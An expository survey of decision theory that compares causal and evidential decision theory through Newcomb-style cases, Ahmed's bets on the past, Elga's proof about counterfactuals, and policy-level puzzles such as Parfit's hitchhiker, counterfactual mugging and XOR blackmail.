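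Some acts are also harder to predict than others. Spencer and Wells's Semi-Frustrater scans half of an agent's brain to predict which of two buttons she will press, and puts $100 in the box connected to the other button. The prediction is right 90% of the time if she uses her right hand but only 50% of the time if she uses her left. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand, so her average payoff is 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 with her right hand and $50 with her left.

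For each button, pressing with the right hand pays $5 more whatever is in the boxes, so the dominance argument for two-boxing is also an argument against using her left hand. Spencer and Wells conclude that the principle behind the argument is false, although they still favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Many causalists will prefer to keep the principle and accept the $15.

### Can anyone foresee how a tie will break?

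Lu thinks the traveller in Damascus already has the equivalent of the coin the merchant is selling. Once her deliberation ends in a tie, she has no reason to prefer either city, and wherever she goes will seem random to her. On this view, Death could simulate her deliberation, but he would learn only that it ends in a tie.

But an event that seems random to her can be predictable to someone else. *Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes that she breaks ties by a mental process in which she can't detect a pattern, but whose result Death can foresee. Software often works like this. A program that breaks ties with a random-number generator may be unable to predict which option it will pick, but anyone who knows the generator's starting value can work it out.

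Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* separates the possibilities. In the table, survival is again worth 10 and d is the merchant's fee.

| What Death can predict | Average for CDT | Average for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how she breaks a tie | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How she breaks a tie only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the top two rows. EDT does better only in the case Ahmed needs, where Death can foresee how she breaks ties but not how the coin lands. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided in that case either. If she is undecided, she is certain to die, so any definite choice looks better. But if she settles on a city, the other one looks better, and if she settles on the coin, she could save the fee by going straight to either city. So CDT doesn't recommend any choice or any state of indecision. Schwarz finds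 this awkward and suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or may need an extra rule for ranking unstable states. By one natural measure, deciding to toss the coin ranks highest.

Lu also argues that the coin would be a bad purchase even if Death could foresee everything else, and compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In one case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, so the gadget deprives him of useful information and CDT recommends it. In the other, he picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget only leaves a scar in the second case, and that people who would pay for Ahmed's coin are confusing the two cases.

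Solomon supports this by arguing that, at the tie, the traveller's credence of 1/2 that she will die in Aleppo reflects her ignorance of where Death is. If he is there, using the coin halves her chance of dying, and if he isn't, it raises her chance from 0 to 1/2. Solomon thinks she could reasonably be indifferent to the coin even before considering the fee.

Both arguments hold the opponent's position fixed, as CDT does, so they will persuade people who already accept CDT. If the goalkeeper with closed eyes keeps up his record, kickers score 1% of the time without the gadget and half the time with it. Lu accepts that CDT's followers do badly in Ahmed's case, given its assumptions, but blames their situation. That defence is harder to make in the seller's case, because her customers can refuse to buy.

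### Repairing the theory

Some causalists would rather change CDT than defend its advice, for example by allowing only ratifiable acts. But the Adversarial Offer has no ratifiable acts. If the buyer is sure he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he is sure he will refuse, both boxes look full. An unpredictable coin would give him a ratifiable option, unless the seller leaves both boxes empty for anyone she expects to toss one.

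Ratifiability can also favour a poor option. Spencer and Wells describe a case by Skyrms in which an agent chooses one of three shells, J, K and L. If a reliable predictor expected her to choose J, J contains $1 and the others are empty. If the predictor expected K, K contains $9, L contains $10 and J is empty. If the predictor expected L, the amounts in K and L are swapped. Only J is ratifiable, so an agent who chooses only ratifiable options gets about $1 when she could have had about $9.

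A causalist could instead evaluate whole policies and stick to the best one. On Monday, refusing both offers is better than paying 20 cents, so this rule avoids the Dutch book. But it doesn't help with the basic offer, which involves only one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it hard to say when the policy should start. If it starts with the agent's first decision, what she should do in Newcomb's problem can depend on whether she made a trivial choice, such as whether to eat a peppermint, the day before a predictor examined her. It is also unclear whether the buyer's choice and his wife's belong to one policy if she decides on Monday whether to pay from their joint account.

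Risk aversion offers more protection. Solomon uses a version of CDT that gives less weight to the chance of a better outcome, for example by squaring its probability. In the Frustrater, an agent might have a credence of 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted she would take the envelope, and 0.25 for each box. With squaring, she would value each box at $31.25, so she would take the envelope, which holds $40.

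The same rule can protect the seller's customer. If he thinks each box is equally likely to hold the money, he values each at −$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25 and refuses to buy. To be sure of selling him a box, she has to put in more than $4, which is profitable only if she predicts his choice correctly more than 75% of the time. Risk aversion raises the accuracy she needs, but a good enough predictor can still exploit him. Being risk-averse doesn't help with Ahmed's coin, which is as risky as choosing a city.

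Another defence is that the buyer shouldn't have precise credences about the boxes. Borchert argues that a predictor's record can justify a precise probability that a box is empty given that the agent takes it, without justifying a precise unconditional probability that it is empty. CDT needs the unconditional probability, so it gives no advice in the Frustrater, and Borchert thinks the same may be true of Ahmed's case and the Adversarial Offer. If an agent loses money because she had credences her evidence didn't support, the loss isn't evidence against her decision theory.

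A rule that gives no advice is of little use to her, so she needs another one for imprecise credences. She could consider every probability that her evidence allows and choose the option with the best worst case. This rule can favour taking the envelope and refusing the seller's offer, and it still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Borchert notes the drawback that it can also lead people to turn down new information.

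The more imprecise the buyer's credences are, the more the rule protects him. Let m be the lowest probability his credences allow for a given box being full. He buys only if m × X is above 1, so the seller needs an accuracy above 1 − m to profit. If m is 0.4, she has to be right more than 60% of the time, and if m is 0, she can't profit at all. She might also try to make his credences more precise by publishing a long record of predicting each box equally often. That would seem to justify a credence of 1/2, at least until he noticed which box he was leaning toward.

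Many of these repairs aim to let people refuse the seller's boxes but still take both of Newcomb's. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* shows how hard it is to do both. It doubles the money in the Frustrater's boxes to $200 and lets the agent take the $40 envelope for free or pay $20 for it. A second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if he expected her to pay. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should presumably take the free envelope here. But if the predictors are perfect, EDT recommends paying, because she can then expect $60 instead of $40, while CDT recommends a box. No weighted average of the two theories' values ranks the free envelope first. Gallow and Spencer had each proposed a theory that gives the desired verdicts in the two original problems, but in the combined problem Gallow's recommends a box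 and Spencer's recommends paying.

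## Can causal decision theory fail with no predictor, copy or hidden trait?

In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, CDT recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose, offered by a bookmaker who knows nothing about her. The case applies to anyone who believes that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything they do.

### Betting on the Past

Suzie has to choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2 now.

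| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie is a soft determinist. She thinks the past and the laws have already settled which bet she will take, but that her choice is still free, at least in the sense that a decision theory should be able to advise her about it. She can therefore work out that she will never win or lose $10, because if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1, and if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1.

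CDT recommends Bet 1 all the same, for the following reasons.

1. Suzie can't influence the distant past. To remove any doubt about this, Ahmed makes P a claim about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and what follows from it under the actual laws.
2. To evaluate a bet, CDT asks what would happen if she took it. Causalists usually answer with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. If she isn't in fact going to take the bet, we imagine a world that matches ours until just before the choice. A small miracle then breaks our laws, perhaps by making one extra neuron fire, and she takes the bet.
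3. The world of 10 million BC is the same whichever bet we imagine her taking, so P is true in both cases or false in both. If p is her credence in P, CDT has to use p for both bets.
4. Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is.

EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, so it recommends Bet 2.

Further deliberation doesn't change CDT's advice here, unlike in cases where becoming sure that you will choose an option makes CDT recommend another. Once Suzie is sure that she will take Bet 1, she is sure that P is false, and therefore that Bet 1 will lose her $1 and Bet 2 would have lost her $10. She still prefers Bet 1, which makes it ratifiable, and she won't regret taking it.

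Ahmed argues that Bet 1 is in effect a bet at ten to one that the laws of nature are about to break, since it pays $10 only in worlds where a miracle occurs. He reports that everyone he has asked, in seminars and pubs, prefers Bet 2, including causalists, who defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem but insisted that their theory doesn't recommend Bet 1.

They might say that the table is misleading, because two of its four outcomes can't happen. If we delete those two, CDT recommends Bet 2. But CDT as it stands doesn't allow deleting them. Until Suzie knows what she will do, p is above zero, and CDT gives the impossible $10 win the same weight as the possible $1 win.

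A causalist could instead deny that an act can be both free and determined. Ahmed answers that causal decision theory runs into trouble even if the laws are only probabilistic. Suppose some past state is 20% likely if Suzie takes Bet 1 and 80% likely if she takes Bet 2. If the state obtained, Bet 1 pays $3 and Bet 2 pays $1. If it didn't, Bet 1 costs $1 and Bet 2 costs $3. Bet 1 is now better by $2 whether or not the state obtained, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. This version should worry causalists less, because it is Newcomb's problem with a past state in place of the opaque box, and they already accept lower average winnings there.

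### What the bookmaker needs to know

The bookmaker doesn't need to know in advance whether P is true, or anything else about Suzie, so the case passes the access test. It also passes the swap test, because if a different way of reasoning had led her to the same bet, she would have won or lost the same dollar.

This correlation follows from determinism alone, not from a common cause in the brain, so the tickle defence doesn't apply. Taking Bet 1 would still prove that P is false, whatever Suzie learns about her desires and inclinations.

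A defender of CDT could reply that the case implicitly contains a perfect predictor. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, remark that if determinism is true, there is always, in a sense, an infallible predictor. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* explicitly treats the laws of nature as one. But such a predictor would be present whenever anyone chooses anything, and nobody would have to build it. Ahmed adds that only a "space cadet" (Richard Jeffrey's term) could seriously believe that a supernatural predictor had foreseen his next act, whereas some of Ahmed's own friends are soft determinists.

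### Betting on the laws of nature

In a companion case, the agent bets on the laws of nature. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) gives a simple version. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are laws of nature without exceptions. The agent can endorse D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She thinks D is more likely true than false, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should endorse D.

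CDT doesn't give this answer if it relies on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Suppose D is true and she endorses it. If she had denied it, a small miracle would have had to occur, which would have made D false and her denial correct. Now suppose D is true and she denies it. If she had endorsed it, a miracle would again have made D false, so she would still have been wrong. And if D is false, endorsing it would be wrong. So whenever endorsing D would be correct, denying it would be correct too, and CDT therefore never ranks endorsing above denying, even if she is 99% confident that D is true.

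McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* repeats an example of the same problem from the philosopher Cian Dorr. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law, and the law is true. On Lewis's theory, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake.

### Elga's proof

Elga proves that causalists cannot get both the natural answer about D and the two-boxing answer in a matched Newcomb problem by finding a better rule for supposing that an agent performs an act. The proof covers every theory on which an act's value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent performs it. These theories include EDT and the best-known versions of CDT.

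To construct the matched problem, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises her hand. Her credences are the same as before, but she now gets a large benefit M if H is true and a small benefit T if she keeps her hand down.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep hand down | M + T | T |

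She can't influence the state of the world in 1900, and keeping her hand down is better by T in both columns. Anyone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes for this reason should also keep their hand down.

If D is true, H is true exactly when she raises her hand. This rules out two combinations, so they get probability zero. The letters in the next table stand for the other probabilities on each supposition, and each row adds up to 1.

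| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

For endorsing D to be the better choice in the first problem, she must be more likely to be right if she endorses it than if she denies it, so a > d + f. For keeping her hand down to be better in the second problem however small T is, raising it must not make H more probable, so a + b ≤ d. Since no probability is negative,

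a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a.

This would make a smaller than itself, so no rule can satisfy both requirements.

Elga also proves that no rule can hold both the past and the laws fixed if the agent's credence in D is above 1/2. If it held the laws fixed, a and e would both equal that credence. If it also held the past fixed, d would equal a + b, so d would be at least a. The second row would then add up to more than 1.

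Elga, himself a causalist, says he wishes he didn't have to choose what to give up. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory gives both desired answers because it doesn't evaluate acts this way, but it also faces a proposed counterexample.

### Denying that Suzie has a choice

Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce suggest that cases like Suzie's are not real decisions. Sobel argues that the agent can't consistently think that both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson object that, if this is right, a determinist can never think she has more than one option. In Joyce's more careful version, an agent who believes in determinism can still decide whether to carry an umbrella, because she can describe the possible states as "rain" and "no rain". Suzie can't use such coarse descriptions, because her winnings depend on what the past determines her to do.

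Sandgren and Williamson test this reply with a case in which the past rules out only one of three acts. State P rules out act 1, state Q rules out act 2, and state R rules out act 3.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts remain open in every state, so even Joyce should count this as a decision. If the agent thinks the three states are equally likely, CDT values act 1 at about 33 and each of the others at about 7. But act 1 is certain to yield nothing, because the only state in which it would yield 100 is the one in which the agent cannot choose it. Deliberation helps very little. On one set of starting credences, the agent is 17/19 confident that she will choose act 1 by the time CDT values the three acts equally.

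This seems a good reason to reject the reply. It leaves people without advice in cases where some choices are clearly better than others, and it doesn't cover all the cases.

### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson prefer to change CDT's formula. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, an agent first deletes any outcome that she knows would require a violation of the laws. She then recalculates her credences for each act from the remaining outcomes and applies CDT as usual. Suzie deletes the $10 win and the $10 loss, which leaves a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, a wrong forecast wouldn't normally break any laws, so the agent deletes nothing and takes both boxes.

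They deny that this is EDT under another name. On their view, Suzie ignores the $10 win because trying to bring it about is futile, not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news. They leave open whether similar reasoning applies to foreknowledge from other sources. If a reliable oracle says that a soldier will die in tomorrow's battle, he might reasonably ignore outcomes in which he survives, but their theory doesn't require him to.

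The main difficulty is deciding how sure Suzie must be that an outcome would break the laws before she may delete it. Suppose she is only 99% confident that her bet will match what P implies about it. If she must be certain, she has to keep all four outcomes, and the theory recommends Bet 1, which loses an average of 89 cents by EDT's calculation. If high confidence is enough, a tiny change in her credence can reverse the advice. Sandgren and Williamson also consider letting her delete whatever she knows to be impossible, but they don't choose among these rules.

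Their theory doesn't solve the problem of the bet on the laws, because neither endorsing nor denying D is known to break them. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) offers two ways to hold the laws fixed instead. The first adds impossible worlds to Lewis's theory, so we can imagine a world with our past and our laws in which the agent does something they rule out. The second reads the bet as being about the actual world, so if D is true here, endorsing it would have been correct even in an imagined world where a miracle had broken the laws.

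Both methods have drawbacks. The first requires a theory of worlds that contain contradictions and of which ones are closest to ours. The second requires treating a bet on whether D would be true in the imagined world as not a coherent decision. Holding the laws fixed also brings back Suzie's problem, because P then has the same truth value for both bets. Williamson and Sandgren therefore recommend combining either method with their selective theory.

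### Letting the past vary

Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. On his view, if Frank had been given a glass of water, the laws would have been the same, but the past would have differed in microscopic detail all the way back. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the opaque box would have contained the same amount of money if the agent had chosen differently, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes. CDT also gives the natural answers in both of Ahmed's cases. If Suzie took Bet 1, the past would have caused her to do so, and she would lose.

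Critics have answered with cases that mirror Ahmed's. Williamson and Sandgren describe a scientist who cares only about being right, believes in determinism and is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. On Dorr's view, if she denied that the universe was ever in that state, the past would have been different and her denial could have been correct, so CDT lets her deny what her evidence supports.

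In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment keeps Suzie's payoffs but changes the proposition to the claim that the universe's actual state yesterday, together with whatever the laws are, determines that she takes Bet 2. Dorr's view holds the laws fixed, and the proposition itself specifies yesterday's actual state, so its truth value is the same for both bets, and CDT again recommends the losing one.

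In Elga's matched problem, a causalist who follows Dorr would raise her hand, because H would have been true if she had raised it. Elga suggests that the causalist could tolerate this departure from the dominance argument because the agent in the problem cares about the exact microscopic state of the world in 1900, which hardly anyone does.

### Changing what the agent holds fixed

Kment thinks the mistake is to think that a choice is good because of what it causes. In his example, you and Mary each have a button, and pressing either one will improve the world tomorrow. Mary is going to press hers this evening whatever you do. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it, because the improvement will happen anyway. He concludes that an agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision doesn't affect, assume that the act is compatible with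 them, and ask what would result.

In practice, the agent follows EDT on the assumption that those facts determine her act, follows CDT on the opposite assumption, and averages the results according to her credence in each. Suzie is certain of determinism, so she follows EDT and takes Bet 2. A causalist has to give up a lot to accept Kment's rule, because it restricts the dominance principle and departs from ordinary CDT on some Newcomb problems. It also seems to require a convinced determinist to follow EDT in every decision.

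McNamara keeps CDT's guiding idea and blames the theory of counterfactuals for the failures. Gallow has also proposed revising that theory. McNamara argues that the truth of a counterfactual depends on which question is at issue. For example, it can be right to say that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons if he had fought in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about modern weapons or Caesar's own. On this view, an agent should hold fixed the answer to the question her decision raises, as long as her act can't influence that answer.

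In the bet on the laws, the question is whether D is true, so Suzie holds D fixed and endorses it. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, so she holds that amount fixed and takes both boxes. Betting on the Past raises a question about the past and one about the laws, and she can't hold both answers fixed. McNamara holds neither fixed. His formula then gives the same values as EDT, so Suzie takes Bet 2.

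This gives the desired verdict in all three cases, but the result depends heavily on which questions count. Someone could say that Newcomb's problem raises the question of whether the predictor is accurate, and holding its accuracy fixed would favour one-boxing. McNamara replies that the predictor's accuracy isn't independent of the agent's choice, since the agent could make the forecast wrong by choosing differently. That reply is reasonable, but it still leaves causalists without the single rule for supposing an act that many of them thought they had.

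Fusco challenges the assumption in Elga's proof that the agent has the same credences in both problems. Learning what the prizes are can change an agent's credences, because the prizes affect what she expects to do. Suppose a predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go there. An agent who starts out 75% confident that she will stay values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75, so she becomes more confident that she will stay. Now suppose the predictor paid $20 into the agent's bank account if she expected the agent to stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. The same agent now prefers to go, and becomes more confident that she will. Her credences are the same at the start of both problems but differ by the time she acts.

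In Elga's problems, the agent could likewise become confident of H as she decides to endorse D, and confident that H is false as she decides to keep her hand down in the matched problem. Fusco concludes that the proof doesn't show that CDT must get one of the two problems wrong.

But changing credences isn't enough to give the right answer about D. If CDT holds the past fixed, then a + b = d, and d + f can't be smaller than a. Denying D is therefore at least as good as endorsing it, whatever credences the agent ends up with. CDT still has to let the past vary to recommend endorsing D, and it has to hold the past fixed to recommend two-boxing in the other problem. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different.

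### Could anyone lose money this way?

Ahmed says a bookmaker could take a dollar from everyone who chooses Bet 1, as often as he liked. However, Suzie has no option to refuse both bets. If she did, and had deliberated enough to be sure she wouldn't take Bet 2, she would value Bet 1 at −$1 and refuse both.

Sandgren and Williamson describe a bet that doesn't have this limitation. Simone can refuse it for free. If she accepts, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the past was in a certain state, and loses $10 otherwise. She is 99% confident that it was in that state, but she also knows that the state determines that she will refuse. Under CDT, the expected value of accepting is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, although she can only lose $10 by accepting. If every past that leads her to refuse counts as the winning state, accepting and refusing become equally good as she deliberates only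 when she is about 99.9% confident that she will accept.

Whether Simone would lose money depends on how the bookmaker settles the bet. Nobody can check the complete state of the world in the distant past, so the bookmaker would have to look at what she did. If she accepted, he would infer that the past wasn't in the winning state and collect $10. He would also collect in the imagined world where a small miracle makes her accept, since he would see the same acceptance. Her act would then cause the loss in the ordinary way, and CDT would tell her to refuse. By the same reasoning, CDT would tell Suzie to take Bet 2 from a bookmaker who looked only at her hand.

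To exploit a CDT agent, the bookmaker has to convince her that he will pay according to the past itself, whatever she does. He needs no information before she chooses, but to keep his promise he would eventually need an extremely detailed record of the past and a way to calculate what follows from it. The bet is therefore a poor way to earn money, which suggests that the case shows a flaw in how causalists formulate their theory more than a practical weakness.

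Ahmed would not accept this defence, because he thinks a decision theory has to give good advice about the decisions people actually face, even if those decisions turn out to be determined. Williamson and Sandgren agree that a correct theory never recommends an irrational act, however far-fetched the case. But they and McNamara think CDT can meet this standard once causalists correct its treatment of counterfactuals. The bet on the laws supports Ahmed's side better than Suzie's bets do. A physicist who only wants to endorse the true theory needs no bookmaker, and CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals still gives her no reason to endorse the theory that her evidence supports.

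## Which cases depend on what the agent would do in other circumstances?

Suzie's bookmaker needs no information about her before she bets. A driver who finds a traveller dying in the desert has a harder job, because she can pay him only after he has decided whether to rescue her. If he leaves her, nobody will find out whether she would have paid.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

This case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the driver will take the traveller to the city only if he expects her to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't force her to pay. The rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her.

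Once she is in the city, CDT recommends keeping the money, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. EDT recommends the same, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. If she foresees this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and a driver who is good at detecting lies will leave her to die.

Suppose the driver is right about what she would do with probability r, whatever her policy is. He then rescues her with probability r if her policy is to pay and 1 − r if her policy is to refuse. The two policies are worth

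- paying: r × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = r × $999,000
- refusing: (1 − r) × $1,000,000.

Paying earns more than refusing when 1,999,000 × r > 1,000,000, where r is the probability that the driver is right, so r must exceed about 0.5003. If the driver is right 99% of the time, the paying policy is worth $989,010 and the refusing policy is worth $10,000.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The same choice arises in Newcomb's problem if the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts in the $1 million if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw that both boxes were full. Gibbard and Harper described an early variant, which Greene quotes, where the agent takes the opaque box first, learns what is in it, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well.

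An agent who sees two full boxes gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. CDT and EDT both tell her to take both, so a good predictor will usually have left the million out. If the predictor is right with probability r, the policies are worth

- one box if the million is there, otherwise both: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000 = r × $999,000 + $1,000
- always both: (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000 = (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

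Each is worth exactly $1,000 more than the matching policy in the desert, so the threshold is again 0.5003.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes because the hitchhiker case has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions are unreliable. A causalist can use the same observation. If the traveller values keeping her word at more than $1,000, CDT also recommends paying, so the feeling that she should pay may not be a judgement about decision theory.

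### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits to Nesov, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails.

The coin has landed tails. Under CDT she should refuse, because paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. Under EDT she should also refuse, since she already knows how the coin landed. But before the toss, with a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth

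1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor is right with probability r, paying is the better policy when r is above 0.505. This case is harder to accept than the hitchhiker. A traveller who pays her driver is at least alive because of her policy, whereas an agent who pays on tails gets nothing for her $100.

*Embedded Agency* describes an equivalent card game in which nobody announces a prediction. Alice draws a card that is either High or Low, and Bob estimates the probability that it is High. She may show him the card first. Suppose that an estimate of p costs her p² dollars. When her card is Low, showing it brings his estimate down to 0 and costs her nothing, so both theories tell her to show it. But if she shows every Low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so each High card costs her $1 and her average loss is 50 cents.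 If she always hides her card, Bob's estimate stays at 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents each time. Bob can make these estimates without examining Alice's mind, because he only needs to know whether she usually shows her Low cards.

### XOR blackmail

EDT can also lose money when CDT does not. In XOR blackmail ("XOR" means that exactly one of two things is true), a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter, in which it explains this procedure, only if there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would refuse.

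Once she has received the letter, she can be sure that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. So under EDT, she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. Under CDT, she refuses, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

Refusing is also the better policy. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. Someone who would pay loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound, so her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who would refuse loses money only when there are termites, so her average loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help, since an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays.

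Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reports another case of this kind, by Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. In either case, she expects to do $1 better by betting on the Red Sox, so EDT always bets on them. Over the series, EDT loses an average of $7, while CDT bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $7.

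| Case and moment of choice | CDT | EDT | Policy that earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR blackmail, with the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

### How the driver could find out

All four cases pass the swap test. A traveller who would pay out of habit gets the same lift as one who would pay after long reflection, provided the driver can predict both equally well.

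The access test is harder to apply here because the environment needs a fact about a choice that the agent may never make. If the coin lands heads, nobody asks her for $100, so she never shows whether she would have paid. If she finds the second transparent box empty, her choice doesn't show what she would have done had it been full. The driver has to decide whether to give her a ride before she can show whether she will pay him.

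If the traveller is a program and the driver has her code, he could inspect her by running the code on the input "you have arrived in the city".

The driver could also study the traveller's face for signs of lying while she promises to pay. This reveals what she expects to do, which may differ from what she will do. A traveller who sincerely but wrongly believes she will pay would pass this test, while a CDT agent who correctly predicts that she won't pay would fail it.

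The driver doesn't need access to her mind if he has a record of her past fares. If she has usually paid earlier drivers, he can guess that she will pay again, and with these stakes his guess only has to be slightly better than chance.

But the threshold of 0.5003 assumes that his accuracy would stay the same if she changed her policy. Like the predictor who relied only on age, sex and education, a driver who rescued only Scots couldn't respond to such a change, so refusing would be the better policy. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses a similar example against FDT, in which a predictor relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run or represent the agent's decision procedure, so it seems FDT should recommend taking both boxes.

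### When later drivers see the record

If the traveller expects future drivers to check whether she paid, CDT can tell her to pay. Suppose that drivers rescue only people who have never refused a fare, and that after each trip there is a probability s that she will need another rescue. Refusing saves her $1,000 now but means that the next driver will leave her behind. Paying is better when

s × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

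or s > 0.001. She faces the same odds after every trip, so if it is worth paying once, it is worth paying every time. Similarly, if the predictors in counterfactual mugging go by what people did on earlier tails, a CDT agent with a clean record should pay her $100 whenever the chance of another game is above about 2%.

CDT recommends paying in these cases because paying has good effects. Schwarz specifies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the victim in his blackmail example is certain never to face a similar situation again, in order to exclude such effects.

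Reputation works less well if everyone knows which trip will be the last. A CDT agent will refuse to pay after that trip, so a driver who understands her won't pick her up for it, however good her record is. Paying for the second-to-last trip therefore gains her nothing, so she refuses to pay for that one too, and the same argument applies to every earlier trip. The argument fails if nobody knows which trip is the last, or if the drivers trust her record without thinking about her incentives.

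### Making a commitment and keeping a plan

A CDT agent with no reputation to protect can still get her ride if she can bind herself in advance. Suppose she can sign a contract that forces her to pay before the driver decides whether to take her. With a 99% accurate driver, signing raises her expected payoff from $10,000 to $989,010, so the contract is worth $979,010 to her. CDT recommends signing because her signature affects what the driver expects.

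If she merely plans to pay, then under CDT she should abandon the plan once she is in the city. The plan may have helped get her there, but abandoning it can't undo the rescue and saves her $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer has a similar problem when he pays on Monday to avoid his own choice on Tuesday.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call an agent time-inconsistent if she plans to act one way in a situation and then acts another way when it arises. They attribute this to bad planning, because she failed to anticipate her own choices. A traveller who foresees that she will refuse to pay is consistent in their sense, but the driver still leaves her in the desert.

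Commitments can be valuable even when nobody is trying to predict the agent. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Satan needs to know only which pieces she takes. Accepting any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend accepting every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have nearly the whole apple and keep Eden.

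In Meacham's example, the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. CDT gives her no reason to bind herself to one-boxing, as was also true with the predictor who relied on her DNA. An EDT agent who hadn't yet learned what was in the boxes would bind herself, because the commitment would be evidence of a favourable forecast.

### The case for judging policies

Several philosophers conclude that we should evaluate an agent's policy first and then approve whatever acts it prescribes. David Gauthier, whom Greene quotes, held that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if the person who has it can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. On this view, a traveller with the best disposition acts rationally when she pays.

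Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave as though one had committed to it. Making a commitment takes foresight and sometimes considerable resources, while an agent who reliably acts as she would have committed herself to act gets the same benefits without making one. They also think a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. But CDT can advise an agent to stop following it in future problems of this kind. Some causalists, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

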